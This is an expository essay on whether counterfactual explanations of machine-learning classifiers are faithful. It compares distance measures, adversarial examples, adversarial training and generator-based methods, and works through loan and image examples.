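In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. They do not mean resemblance to real data, though a realistic counterfactual is probably more convincing. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

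Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation's quality, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model. Tests also should not use human labels for the correct answer, since an explanation must account for the model's mistakes too. For example, most people would expect a counterfactual for the watermark classifier's "smiling" label to change the mouth. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls an image a "false counterfactual" if the smile stays the same and only the watermark's opacity changes. The term is useful to someone looking for models to repair, but such an image is faithful to a model that relies on the watermark.

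Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without defending, three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, since one program could compute the first lender's weighted sum of income and savings while another looked up the same decisions in an enormous table. An exact search for the nearest accepted input would return the same answer for both programs. A counterfactual about inputs can therefore be faithful to how the outputs depend on the inputs, but it can't reveal the steps in between.

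Agreement between two models on a single input is weak evidence that they reason the same way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses pairs of altered language models that give the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, both models answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it has "researcher" as her profession and the other because it has "lawyer".

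Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a faithful method should explain those decisions similarly. Closest counterfactuals can fail this requirement even when they describe the model correctly. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with either an income or savings of at least £40,000. Under L1, the closest counterfactual for an applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £29,000 raises income, while the closest one for an applicant with the two figures swapped raises savings. The explanations differ completely, although the applicants are nearly identical and the rule is the same. The remaining assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently, mainly concerns heat-maps that mark important words or pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, and recommend measuring how faithful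 a method is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute arose over feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the credit for an output. The Shapley value, a common way to do this, is computed by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging these changes over all possible orders. The dispute is over whether to estimate the features not yet revealed from the revealed ones, using correlations in the data, as the observational version does, or to ignore those correlations, as the interventional version does.

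Suppose a second lender scores applicants on income alone. Income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on each, so the score is −1. In the observational version, learning the savings first lowers the best estimate of income from 0 to −0.8, while learning them second changes nothing:

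$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-0.8 - 0) + (-1 - (-1))\big] = -0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{income}} = -0.6$$

Savings thus receive 40% of the attribution for a low score that they did not affect. In the interventional version, savings receive 0 and income receives −1.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both versions have their uses. They recommend the interventional version for a refused loan, where the aim is to explain the bank's model. They trained a linear model to predict defaults on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen with a linear model, because a feature's interventional value equals the change in the model's score when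 the feature is replaced with its average.

Their other case concerns a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response and doesn't care about any particular model. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

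*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position: the answer depends on why the features are correlated. Savings would get credit for the second lender's score if having savings raised people's incomes, but not if a common cause raised both.

The same choice arises for counterfactuals. If the second lender refuses someone, the counterfactual true to its model raises income and leaves savings unchanged. One true to the data raises both, since people who earn more usually save more. This counterfactual is also valid, and it is more plausible, but it would lead the applicant to think savings counted.

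### Four tests

Validity is the easiest property to test, because it only requires running the model on the counterfactual. But Bender and colleagues point out that a method could achieve a perfect flip rate by always returning a prototype of the target class, even if a second, separately trained network also had to accept that prototype. For the watermark classifier, the prototype might be one stock photograph of a smiling person with a watermark, which would flip every output but also change the face, the background and everything else.

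*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar gap in a method that translates a language model's internal states into English. A translation counts as successful if a second network can rebuild the state from it, but it can meet this test and still be wrong about what the state does.

Sensitivity to the model requires an explanation to change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing this for heat-maps by replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the explanations before and after. Dembinsky and colleagues list counterfactuals among the explanations to which the test can apply. The stock photograph fails the test whenever the altered network still labels it "smiling". Random noise passes easily because it differs each time, but it is seldom a valid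 counterfactual. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticizes the original test for letting random noise pass, and adds that randomizing only the top layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may rightly stay similar. Some changes to the weights should not affect a counterfactual, such as the first lender doubling both its weights and its threshold, because it then accepts exactly the same people.

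To test whether a counterfactual recovers the model's mechanism, researchers need to know which feature the model relies on, usually because they planted it. The counterfactual should change that feature and leave the others alone. If the feature is a watermark, an adversarial perturbation can be valid, meaning that it changes the prediction, and highly sensitive to the model's weights, yet fail this test because it adds no visible watermark. A watermark too faint to trigger the detector is the right kind of change but is not valid. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a low-quality image that clearly reveals the feature is more useful than a high-quality one that doesn't. They also warn that a search for the smallest change may exploit small irregularities in the classifier even on the data manifold.

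The last test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees an input, the model's answer to it and a new input, then guesses the model's answer to the new input, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures how much the explanation improves the predictions. This comparison matters because language models acting as predictors can guess without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports.

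An explanation can pass this test and still identify the wrong feature. Someone who believes that the watermark classifier responds to smiles will predict its output correctly on nearly every ordinary photograph, and will be wrong only when a photograph has a smile or a watermark but not both. Conversely, a counterfactual with a watermark in the bottom corner identifies the mechanism but doesn't show whether a watermark at the top would have the same effect.

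### How much one counterfactual can explain

That limitation is central to White and d'Avila Garcez's argument that counterfactual instances explain little without an equation to support them. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have granted it if he earned $35,000. His salary may have no effect on the model's output until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't reveal the relative importance of the features, the shape of their effects or how they interact. White and d'Avila Garcez take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must include a generalization about how the outcome changes when one intervenes on its causes.

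The CLEAR method fits an equation to the model's outputs around the input and reports the equation's error. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's status to "married" raised this to 0.57, whereas the equation predicted 0.61. The equation supplies much of what a single instance lacks, but it still requires a notion of closeness, because someone has to decide which inputs count as nearby.

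*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) applies Woodward's theory and reaches a milder verdict. A feature is a cause of the output if some change to it, however large, alters the output while the other features stay fixed. On this view, a valid counterfactual always gives some causal information, but often only a partial understanding, because requiring closeness can hide other causes. Suppose a bank deliberately chooses a distance that puts any change of race further away than changes to income, savings or debt. Its explanations will then never mention race, even if changing race alone would have reversed the decision. Causes can also be left out without bad intent, as when the first lender's "save £20,000 more" omits income, which has twice the weight.

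Baron's guarantee of genuine causal information is weaker than it sounds, because Baron treats features that change together as one cause and each of them as part of that cause. If a counterfactual raises someone's income and changes their marital status, marital status counts as part of the cause even if the model ignores it.

To prevent omissions, Baron would give people a complete list of causes and a separate list of nearby counterfactuals as practical advice. The complete list requires checking combinations of features as well as single ones, and 20 features form more than a million combinations. Baron leaves open whether this is computationally feasible.

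In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman objects to talk of causes here because a model is a mathematical function, and only the computer running it has causes and effects. But Buijsman accepts that outputs depend counterfactually on inputs, so the worry about omitted features remains and can be stated in terms of that dependence.

A defender of counterfactual explanations can reply that a local explanation claims less than these critics demand. Wachter and colleagues did not offer to convey the model's internal logic, and they suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may often be more helpful than the closest one. This is a good answer to White and d'Avila Garcez, because a bank that tells Mr Jones about $35,000 has said nothing false about $34,000 and an MBA, and he may not need the equation.

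The reply is weaker against Baron, because Wachter and colleagues also wanted explanations to give people grounds for contesting a decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether race affected the decision. A few diverse counterfactuals are less likely to omit race's role, but they could still do so.

But even a modest explanation makes some claim about the model. In the standard wording of Wachter and colleagues, the model gave its output *because* certain variables had certain values, which implies that those variables mattered. It is therefore fair to require that a counterfactual change only features that the output depends on, but not that it change all of them. A counterfactual that raises both income and savings meets this requirement for the first lender, but not for the lender that looks only at income.

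## Distance in pixels and raw features

For an image classifier, the features are pixels. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white) in a grey image, or three such numbers in a colour image. The nearest counterfactual in pixel distance often looks exactly like the original image. Pixel distance still looks like the natural choice for being faithful to the model, because a neural network usually responds at least slightly to every pixel, so a counterfactual that changes pixels seems certain to change only things the output depends on.

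### Four distances between images

Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the $i$-th number of the image. For any $p \geq 1$, the Lp distance is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L1 and L2 are the cases $p = 1$ and $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, L-infinity, is the largest change to any one number.

As in the lender's case, minimising L0 (the count of changed numbers) or L1 tends to change only a few pixels, while minimising L2 spreads the change over all of them in proportion to their effect. Minimising L-infinity tends to change every pixel by the same amount, because once one pixel has moved by 0.02, moving the others by 0.02 adds nothing to the distance.

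For distances that spread a change out, the number of pixels strongly affects how much a small change can move the score. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. If every value with a positive weight is raised by 0.02 and every other value is lowered by 0.02, each adds 0.001 to the score. The score rises by 0.78 for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 values, and by about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. The L-infinity distance is 0.02 in both cases, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the photograph's score by only about 0.4, because most of its effects cancel out.

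The table shows the smallest change that raises this classifier's score by 1, assuming at least 20 pixels can move across the whole scale.

| Distance | What it measures | 784 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many numbers change | 20 | 20 |
| L1 | Total size of the changes | 20 | 20 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squares | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.026 | 0.00013 |

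A larger image makes no difference to L0 or L1. Under L-infinity, the change to each number in the photograph shrinks to about a thirtieth of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much this arithmetic explains. According to Freiesleben, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed neural networks' vulnerability to small changes to their near-linearity, while Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. But the contrast between sparse and spread-out changes does appear in real networks. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a 2022 thesis, studied a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A sparse attack caused misclassification by altering 1.27% of the pixels, whereas L-infinity attacks alter almost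 all of them. After the network was trained against L-infinity attacks, the sparse attack still worked but had to alter 2.44% of the pixels. The thesis infers that the two kinds of change exploit different features of the image. If so, the choice of distance determines which of the features the network relies on appear in an explanation, as it did for the lender's income and savings.

For tabular data, there are reasons to choose one distance over another. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) argues for L1 when features are independent, because a person's total effort is the sum of the efforts spent on each, and for L0 because people can work on only a few features at a time. Neither reason applies to images, because people don't put effort into improving individual pixels.

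### The search that also finds adversarial examples

The search for the nearest counterfactual can be written in one line:

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that researchers had been solving this problem since 2014 to fool neural networks. The first work on adversarial examples used L2 for $d$, and later work solved the same problem with other distances. Wachter and colleagues knew of the overlap and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". The overlap is still a problem for people who want to explain image classifiers. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) write in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals are prone to return adversarial examples.

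Two methods can pose the same problem and still return different answers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, put bounds on the difference. They compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks, one by Carlini and Wagner and one called DeepFool, for a model whose score is locally linear with weights $w$. Let $m$ be the rise in score needed to reach the boundary. If the distance is squared L2, and $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the prediction loss, the changes are

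$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2 + \lambda}\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Both changes point straight at the decision boundary and differ only in length. This difference approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, and it is smaller for inputs that start near the boundary.

For example, under the first lender's rule, with weights of 2 and 1, the refused applicant needs two more points. A DeepFool attack would add £8,000 to the applicant's income and £4,000 to their savings, the same change as the L2 counterfactual found earlier. With $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual search adds £6,667 to income and £3,333 to savings, which brings the score to 9.67, just short of the boundary.

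Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on neural networks trained on records of people's incomes and of defendants on bail. For each person they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from the counterfactual method and the two attacks had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. These results cover only tabular data, where an attack's output looks like ordinary advice, but they make it hard to argue that searches for explanations and for attacks find different things in the model.

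### The argument for the nearest flip

A counterfactual produced by an attack can still be faithful to the model. The argument for measuring distance in pixels is simple. The classifier receives only pixels, so a change in pixels describes the change in its input directly. If that change flips the output, the output depends on those pixels, and the smallest change that flips it includes nothing unnecessary. On this argument, the nearest flip is the most faithful counterfactual, and if it looks like noise to us, that is because the classifier responds to patterns that we see as noise.

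Browne and Swift accept that the classifier's inputs are pixels, but see this as the source of the trouble. They ask why the same computation should enlighten a loan applicant but baffle someone looking at a photograph. One of the two answers Wachter and colleagues had offered was that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many variables. Browne and Swift reply that Su and colleagues changed only a single pixel, which anyone can see, and could still push most images into at least one wrong class. Making a change sparse enough to find easily therefore does not make it an explanation.

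The other answer was that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they do not come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying, since people see manipulated images all the time. Other researchers have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

On their account, individual pixels lack meaning. An applicant knows what income is, and would understand an explanation that mentioned race even while objecting to it. But nobody would understand the redness of one pixel as a reason for calling a picture a building. Meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers, are spread over different pixels in every photograph, so neither a sparse nor a dense change to pixels will isolate them.

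This is a good explanation of why pixel counterfactuals fail to inform people, but it doesn't refute the argument about faithfulness. If changing one pixel flips the output, that is a fact about the classifier, even if people learn little from it. Whether people understand a feature also doesn't determine whether changing it is an explanation or an attack, as Freiesleben shows with a loan applicant who falsely claims to have two more pets than they do. Everyone understands the number of pets, but the false claim is plainly a way of tricking the bank's model.

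According to Freiesleben, a model must misclassify an input for it to be an adversarial example, but not for it to be a counterfactual. A classifier that gives the correct label to every image that has one would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only needs to be within some chosen distance. Attackers may prefer an example farther away than the closest one, because more distant examples fool other models more reliably.

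On this view, the closest image that the classifier assigns to a different class is usually an adversarial example, because real images of different classes lie far apart. The vast regions between them contain no training data, the classifier's outputs there are unreliable, and a search for the closest input of another class will probably end in one of these regions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also requires that a person would still classify an adversarial image correctly. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, and rejects misclassification as the criterion.

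Freiesleben's distinction is useful for deciding which counterfactuals reveal errors. But we can't use it to identify unfaithful ones, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

### Features that people cannot see

The best support for the argument comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

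$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta} y\,g(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that ordinary photographs contain many features that help predict the label but are not robust. Classifiers learn them because training rewards the use of any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it.

To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like the original photographs with wrong labels. Yet a new classifier trained on it got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so the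 visible features pointed to the wrong answer. A new classifier trained on this version still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the near-invisible changes, so those changes must carry real information about the classes.

If a classifier relies on such features, a counterfactual that looks like noise may accurately show what the classifier's decision depends on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on these features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that force explanations to look sensible would then hide part of what the model does.

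It is less clear how unfamiliar these features are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features.

### Why the smallest change can mislead

Some flips don't involve predictive features, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. To detect these bugs, they trained four more networks, identical to the attacked one except for their random starting points. They measured how much each successful attack changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference between ordinary images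 of the two classes. An attack that alters a predictive feature should affect these networks too, because they will have learned the same feature.

When the attack could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful flips moved the siblings by less than a tenth of that usual difference. The proportion fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly at 1/255, so the 64.3% figure describes only the minority that flip most easily, which are the images whose nearest counterfactual is a minute change.

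Crawford and colleagues also made flips that deliberately spared the siblings. About 86% of these images went back to their original class after the random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. A classifier trained on such images with the new labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, scored at most 11.3% on ordinary photographs, close to guessing.

A bug is still a real dependence of the output on the input, and it is highly sensitive to the model. But it does not recover the mechanism, because it reveals almost nothing about how the network sorts ordinary images. The last step in the argument is therefore the weak one. Choosing the smallest change kept an irrelevant switch of gender out of the lender's explanation, but with an image classifier it can leave out the features the classifier mostly relies on and keep a quirk, because exploiting the quirk takes a smaller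 change.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest why such changes look like noise. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore nudge many unrelated features by tiny amounts that add up to a large effect on the target. In the last stage of the ResNet18 network, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones, as measured with a tool that separates overlapping features. If this account is right, a noisy change that flips the label from "dog" to "cat" may involve hundreds of features unrelated to cats. Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the effect it explains.

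### The same distance on a different classifier

The noise largely disappears when the classifier has been through adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This discourages the classifier from relying on any feature that a small change can reverse. Flipping its output then requires changing more robust features, which tend to be visible.

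Ilyas and colleagues analyse this in a simple model where each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Suppose two independent features distinguish cats from dogs. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features predict the class equally well. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for ear shape and 10 for texture. For an average cat, each feature contributes 1 to the total score of 2.

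The nearest flip under L2 changes the texture by 0.198 and the ears by 0.02. It turns the cat's texture into a dog's and leaves the ears almost unchanged, although ears supplied half the evidence. Adversarial training pushes the classifier's learned variances towards equality. If they became equal, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.1, and the nearest flip would change the ears by 1 and the texture by 0.1. This change would be five times as long and visible to anyone.

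The counterfactuals become legible here because the classifier changes, while the distance stays the same. A legible counterfactual for an adversarially trained network is not evidence about the standard network it replaces, which may rely on the texture. Someone who can choose which model to deploy can take this legibility as a reason to choose the robust one. *Counterfactual Training* builds on the same idea, reusing counterfactuals generated during training as adversarial examples to make the model more robust and its explanations more plausible. Changing the classifier doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

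Several years ago, this was the main way of making counterfactuals directly in pixels. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) called robustness to L2 changes necessary for them. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, then compared distances on a robust network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They set a maximum distance and looked within it for the image that the network most confidently assigned to the target class, rather than for the nearest image that changed the prediction. This gives up some closeness to make the change visible, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also advises against changes that are too subtle.

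L1 distance produced isolated pixels in unnatural colours, and L2 distance altered the background as well as the object. Boreiko and colleagues proposed a compromise, the Lp distance with $p$ = 1.5. They showed 18 machine-learning researchers counterfactuals for 94 images and asked which ones had each of three properties.

| Share of counterfactuals judged to be | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
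| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Showing meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

These answers measure what people find convincing, so they can't show that L1.5 is the most faithful of the three. Better evidence comes from a mistake that the counterfactuals exposed. When the target class was "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, text-like marks kept appearing in the images. Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training photographs of these apples, 53 of them from the same picture agency. When they added that agency's watermark to test images, the robust network's precision for the class (the share of its "Granny Smith" labels that were correct) fell from 61.1% to 43.8%, and a standard network's fell from 90.3% to 53.2%.

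The robust network's counterfactuals had thus revealed a shortcut that the network used. The standard network used it too, but its counterfactuals reached high confidence without showing any feature of the target class, so only a direct test with the watermark revealed the shortcut.

### A medical method without a generator

Most current methods avoid noise by using a generative model to produce the counterfactual. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that this explains one black box with another. Their method uses neither a generator nor an adversarially trained classifier. It takes an image that the classifier labels "healthy" and searches for a small change that makes the label "diseased".

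The preparation uses a tool called ReX on images that the classifier already labels diseased. ReX covers parts of an image with a blank value and checks whether the label survives. By refining the parts that matter, it arrives at a small set of pixels sufficient for the label, called a sufficient explanation. A complete explanation is a set that is also necessary, so that blanking it out changes the label. The search then runs as follows:

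1. Find the diseased image closest to the healthy one under L2, and look up its explanation.
2. List the brightness values of the pixels in that explanation, and note where its centre lies.
3. Place a small rectangle at the same spot in the healthy image, or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, take larger steps, up to a limit on the distance, and then try a larger rectangle.
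6. Once the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered patch.

The procedure always stops, though sometimes without finding a counterfactual, and it gives the same result every time. Kelly and colleagues describe the result as approximately minimal.

They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all labelled negative by existing classifiers. A counterfactual counted as a success if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. They measured distance with L1, L2, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares a trained network's responses to them to approximate human judgements of similarity. They kept LPIPS out of the search because it is a black box too.

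The version with complete explanations did best at short distances. It succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 or an SSIM distance of 0.2, and for 67% of the skin images within an LPIPS distance of 0.48 or an SSIM distance of 0.21. A generative adversarial network (GAN) changed the label of most brain scans, but under L1 and L2 all of its images were beyond the largest distance considered, even though 99% of pairs of real scans are within that distance of each other. At longer distances on the skin images, the GAN, a diffusion model (another kind of image generator), and pasting in the explanation from the closest diseased image all succeeded more often than the new method.

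The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled one another far more than the original images did. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the GAN had learned a single transformation for all images.

The comparison favours a method built to make small changes, because generators aim at realistic images and the criterion doesn't reward realism. Kelly and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that an auditor wants to know what the classifier accepts, even if no disease looks like that. If a small patch that no doctor would call a tumour changes the label, the auditor has found a fault. Some of the tested scans contained tumours that the classifier had missed. By Freiesleben's definition, a patch that changes a scan's label creates an adversarial example if the brain is healthy, but not if the scan contains a missed tumour, because the new label is then correct. An auditor could learn the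 same thing about the classifier from the patch in both cases.

Confining the change to one patch, with brightness values from real images, rules out faint noise spread over the whole scan. The change can still exploit a quirk of the classifier, as the one-pixel attacks show. Kelly and colleagues say that every change traces back to evidence the classifier has used before, but the method copies only the brightness values from the diseased image and discards their arrangement. A successful flip therefore shows that a patch of roughly tumour-like brightness in that place is enough to change the classifier's label. It doesn't show whether the classifier labelled the original tumour for the same reason. One could test this by planting a known feature in the training images and checking whether the method finds it.

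## Distance along the data: latent spaces and density paths

Kelly and colleagues avoided generative models because a generator is a second black box. Most other recent methods for images use one anyway, to get counterfactuals that look like real data. A generator learns from examples to turn a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic input. A search that considers only what the generator can produce should avoid the empty regions between classes, where adversarial examples are common. But the generator's latent space differs from the classifier's own feature space, which gives another distance.

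### Searching through a generator

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, proposed an early method of this kind, called REVISE. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a record. For a refused applicant with record $x$, the method works as follows:

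1. Train the VAE on the data that trained the classifier.
2. Encode $x$ to get a starting code.
3. Decode the current code and run the classifier on the resulting record.
4. Move the code a small step in the direction that most reduces the objective below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier accepts the decoded record.

$$\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\,1\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

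Here $z$ is the code, $G$ the decoder, $\ell$ the prediction loss for acceptance, and $c$ a distance that compares the original record with the decoded one, feature by feature. REVISE therefore searches in latent space but measures closeness in features. *Counterfactual Training* likewise runs REVISE with an L1 penalty on the distance from the original input. C-CHVAE, proposed by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci in 2020, measures closeness in latent space. According to *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022), it samples codes within a small L1 distance of the original code and widens the radius until one decodes to an accepted record.

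Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on records of credit-card clients. One client, whom the models predicted would default, had been overdue for 12 months and had most recently paid 80 towards a bill of 2,050. Ustun and colleagues' earlier method for linear models changed the client's marital status and raised the payment to 6,010. REVISE, applied to a neural network, changed seven features. It cut the months overdue to 0.4 but also cut the latest payment to zero, which would be odd advice for someone in arrears. It also put the highest bill of the past six months at 1,549, below the latest bill of 2,060, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction and suggest searching the features directly, with constraints. On images, *Clarity* (2022) found REVISE's counterfactuals generally less noisy than those from a search in pixels, though some were still unrealistic.

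So a generator makes implausible results rarer but can still produce them. The seven changes also don't show which features the network uses, since some features may have changed only because they usually vary with the others.

### When the distance is latent too

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) uses a normalizing flow, a generator that can be run backwards exactly. The flow has as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values, so each image has exactly one code and encoding loses nothing. The method computes the image's code, moves it in whatever direction most increases the classifier's confidence in the target class, and stops when the confidence reaches, say, 99%. It does not penalize pixel changes. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the relevant distance runs along the data manifold, and identify it with straight-line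 distance in latent space. A slight rotation of a handwritten digit, for example, changes many pixels a lot, but they think it should count as a tiny change.

To see how this choice affects an explanation, suppose a generator turns the code $(z_1, z_2)$ into the features $(z_1, 5z_2)$, and a model changes its output when the two features sum to 5. Both features of the original input are zero.

| Counterfactual | Distance in features | Distance in latent space |
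|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | **3.54** | 2.55 |
| (0.19, 4.81) | 4.81 | **0.98** |

The nearest flip in feature space changes both features equally, which matches the model's equal weights. The nearest flip in latent space changes the second feature 25 times as much as the first, because moving one unit along $z_2$ changes that feature by five units. If the generator stretched the first feature instead, the nearest flip in latent space would be (4.81, 0.19) for the same model. A method that searched in latent space but penalized distance in feature space, as REVISE does, would return (2.5, 2.5) if it found the optimum, because this generator can produce any pair of feature values.

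Generators usually draw each latent coordinate from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which would give these two features standard deviations of 1 and 5. The latent distance here is then L2 with each feature divided by its standard deviation, one of the distances Wachter and colleagues tried on the law student data. Barocas and colleagues' objection to scaling by one lender's data applies equally to this distance.

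A latent distance can also absorb correlations between features. Dombrowski and colleagues work out how a small step in latent space changes the input:

$$\delta x \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the direction in which the model's output rises fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and the matrix $J$ shows how much each feature changes with each latent coordinate. A search in feature space would move along the gradient alone. In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) and $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies its second entry by 25.

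For a linear generator of this kind, $JJ^{\top}$ is the covariance matrix of the data. For the lender that scores applicants on income alone, where income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, the gradient in standard deviations is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives (1, 0.8). If an applicant's income is one standard deviation too low, the latent counterfactual therefore raises income by one standard deviation and savings by 0.8, although the lender ignores savings. The observational Shapley value attributed 40% of a low score to savings for the same reason. So even with a perfect generator, minimizing latent distance can fail to reveal that the score depends only on income.

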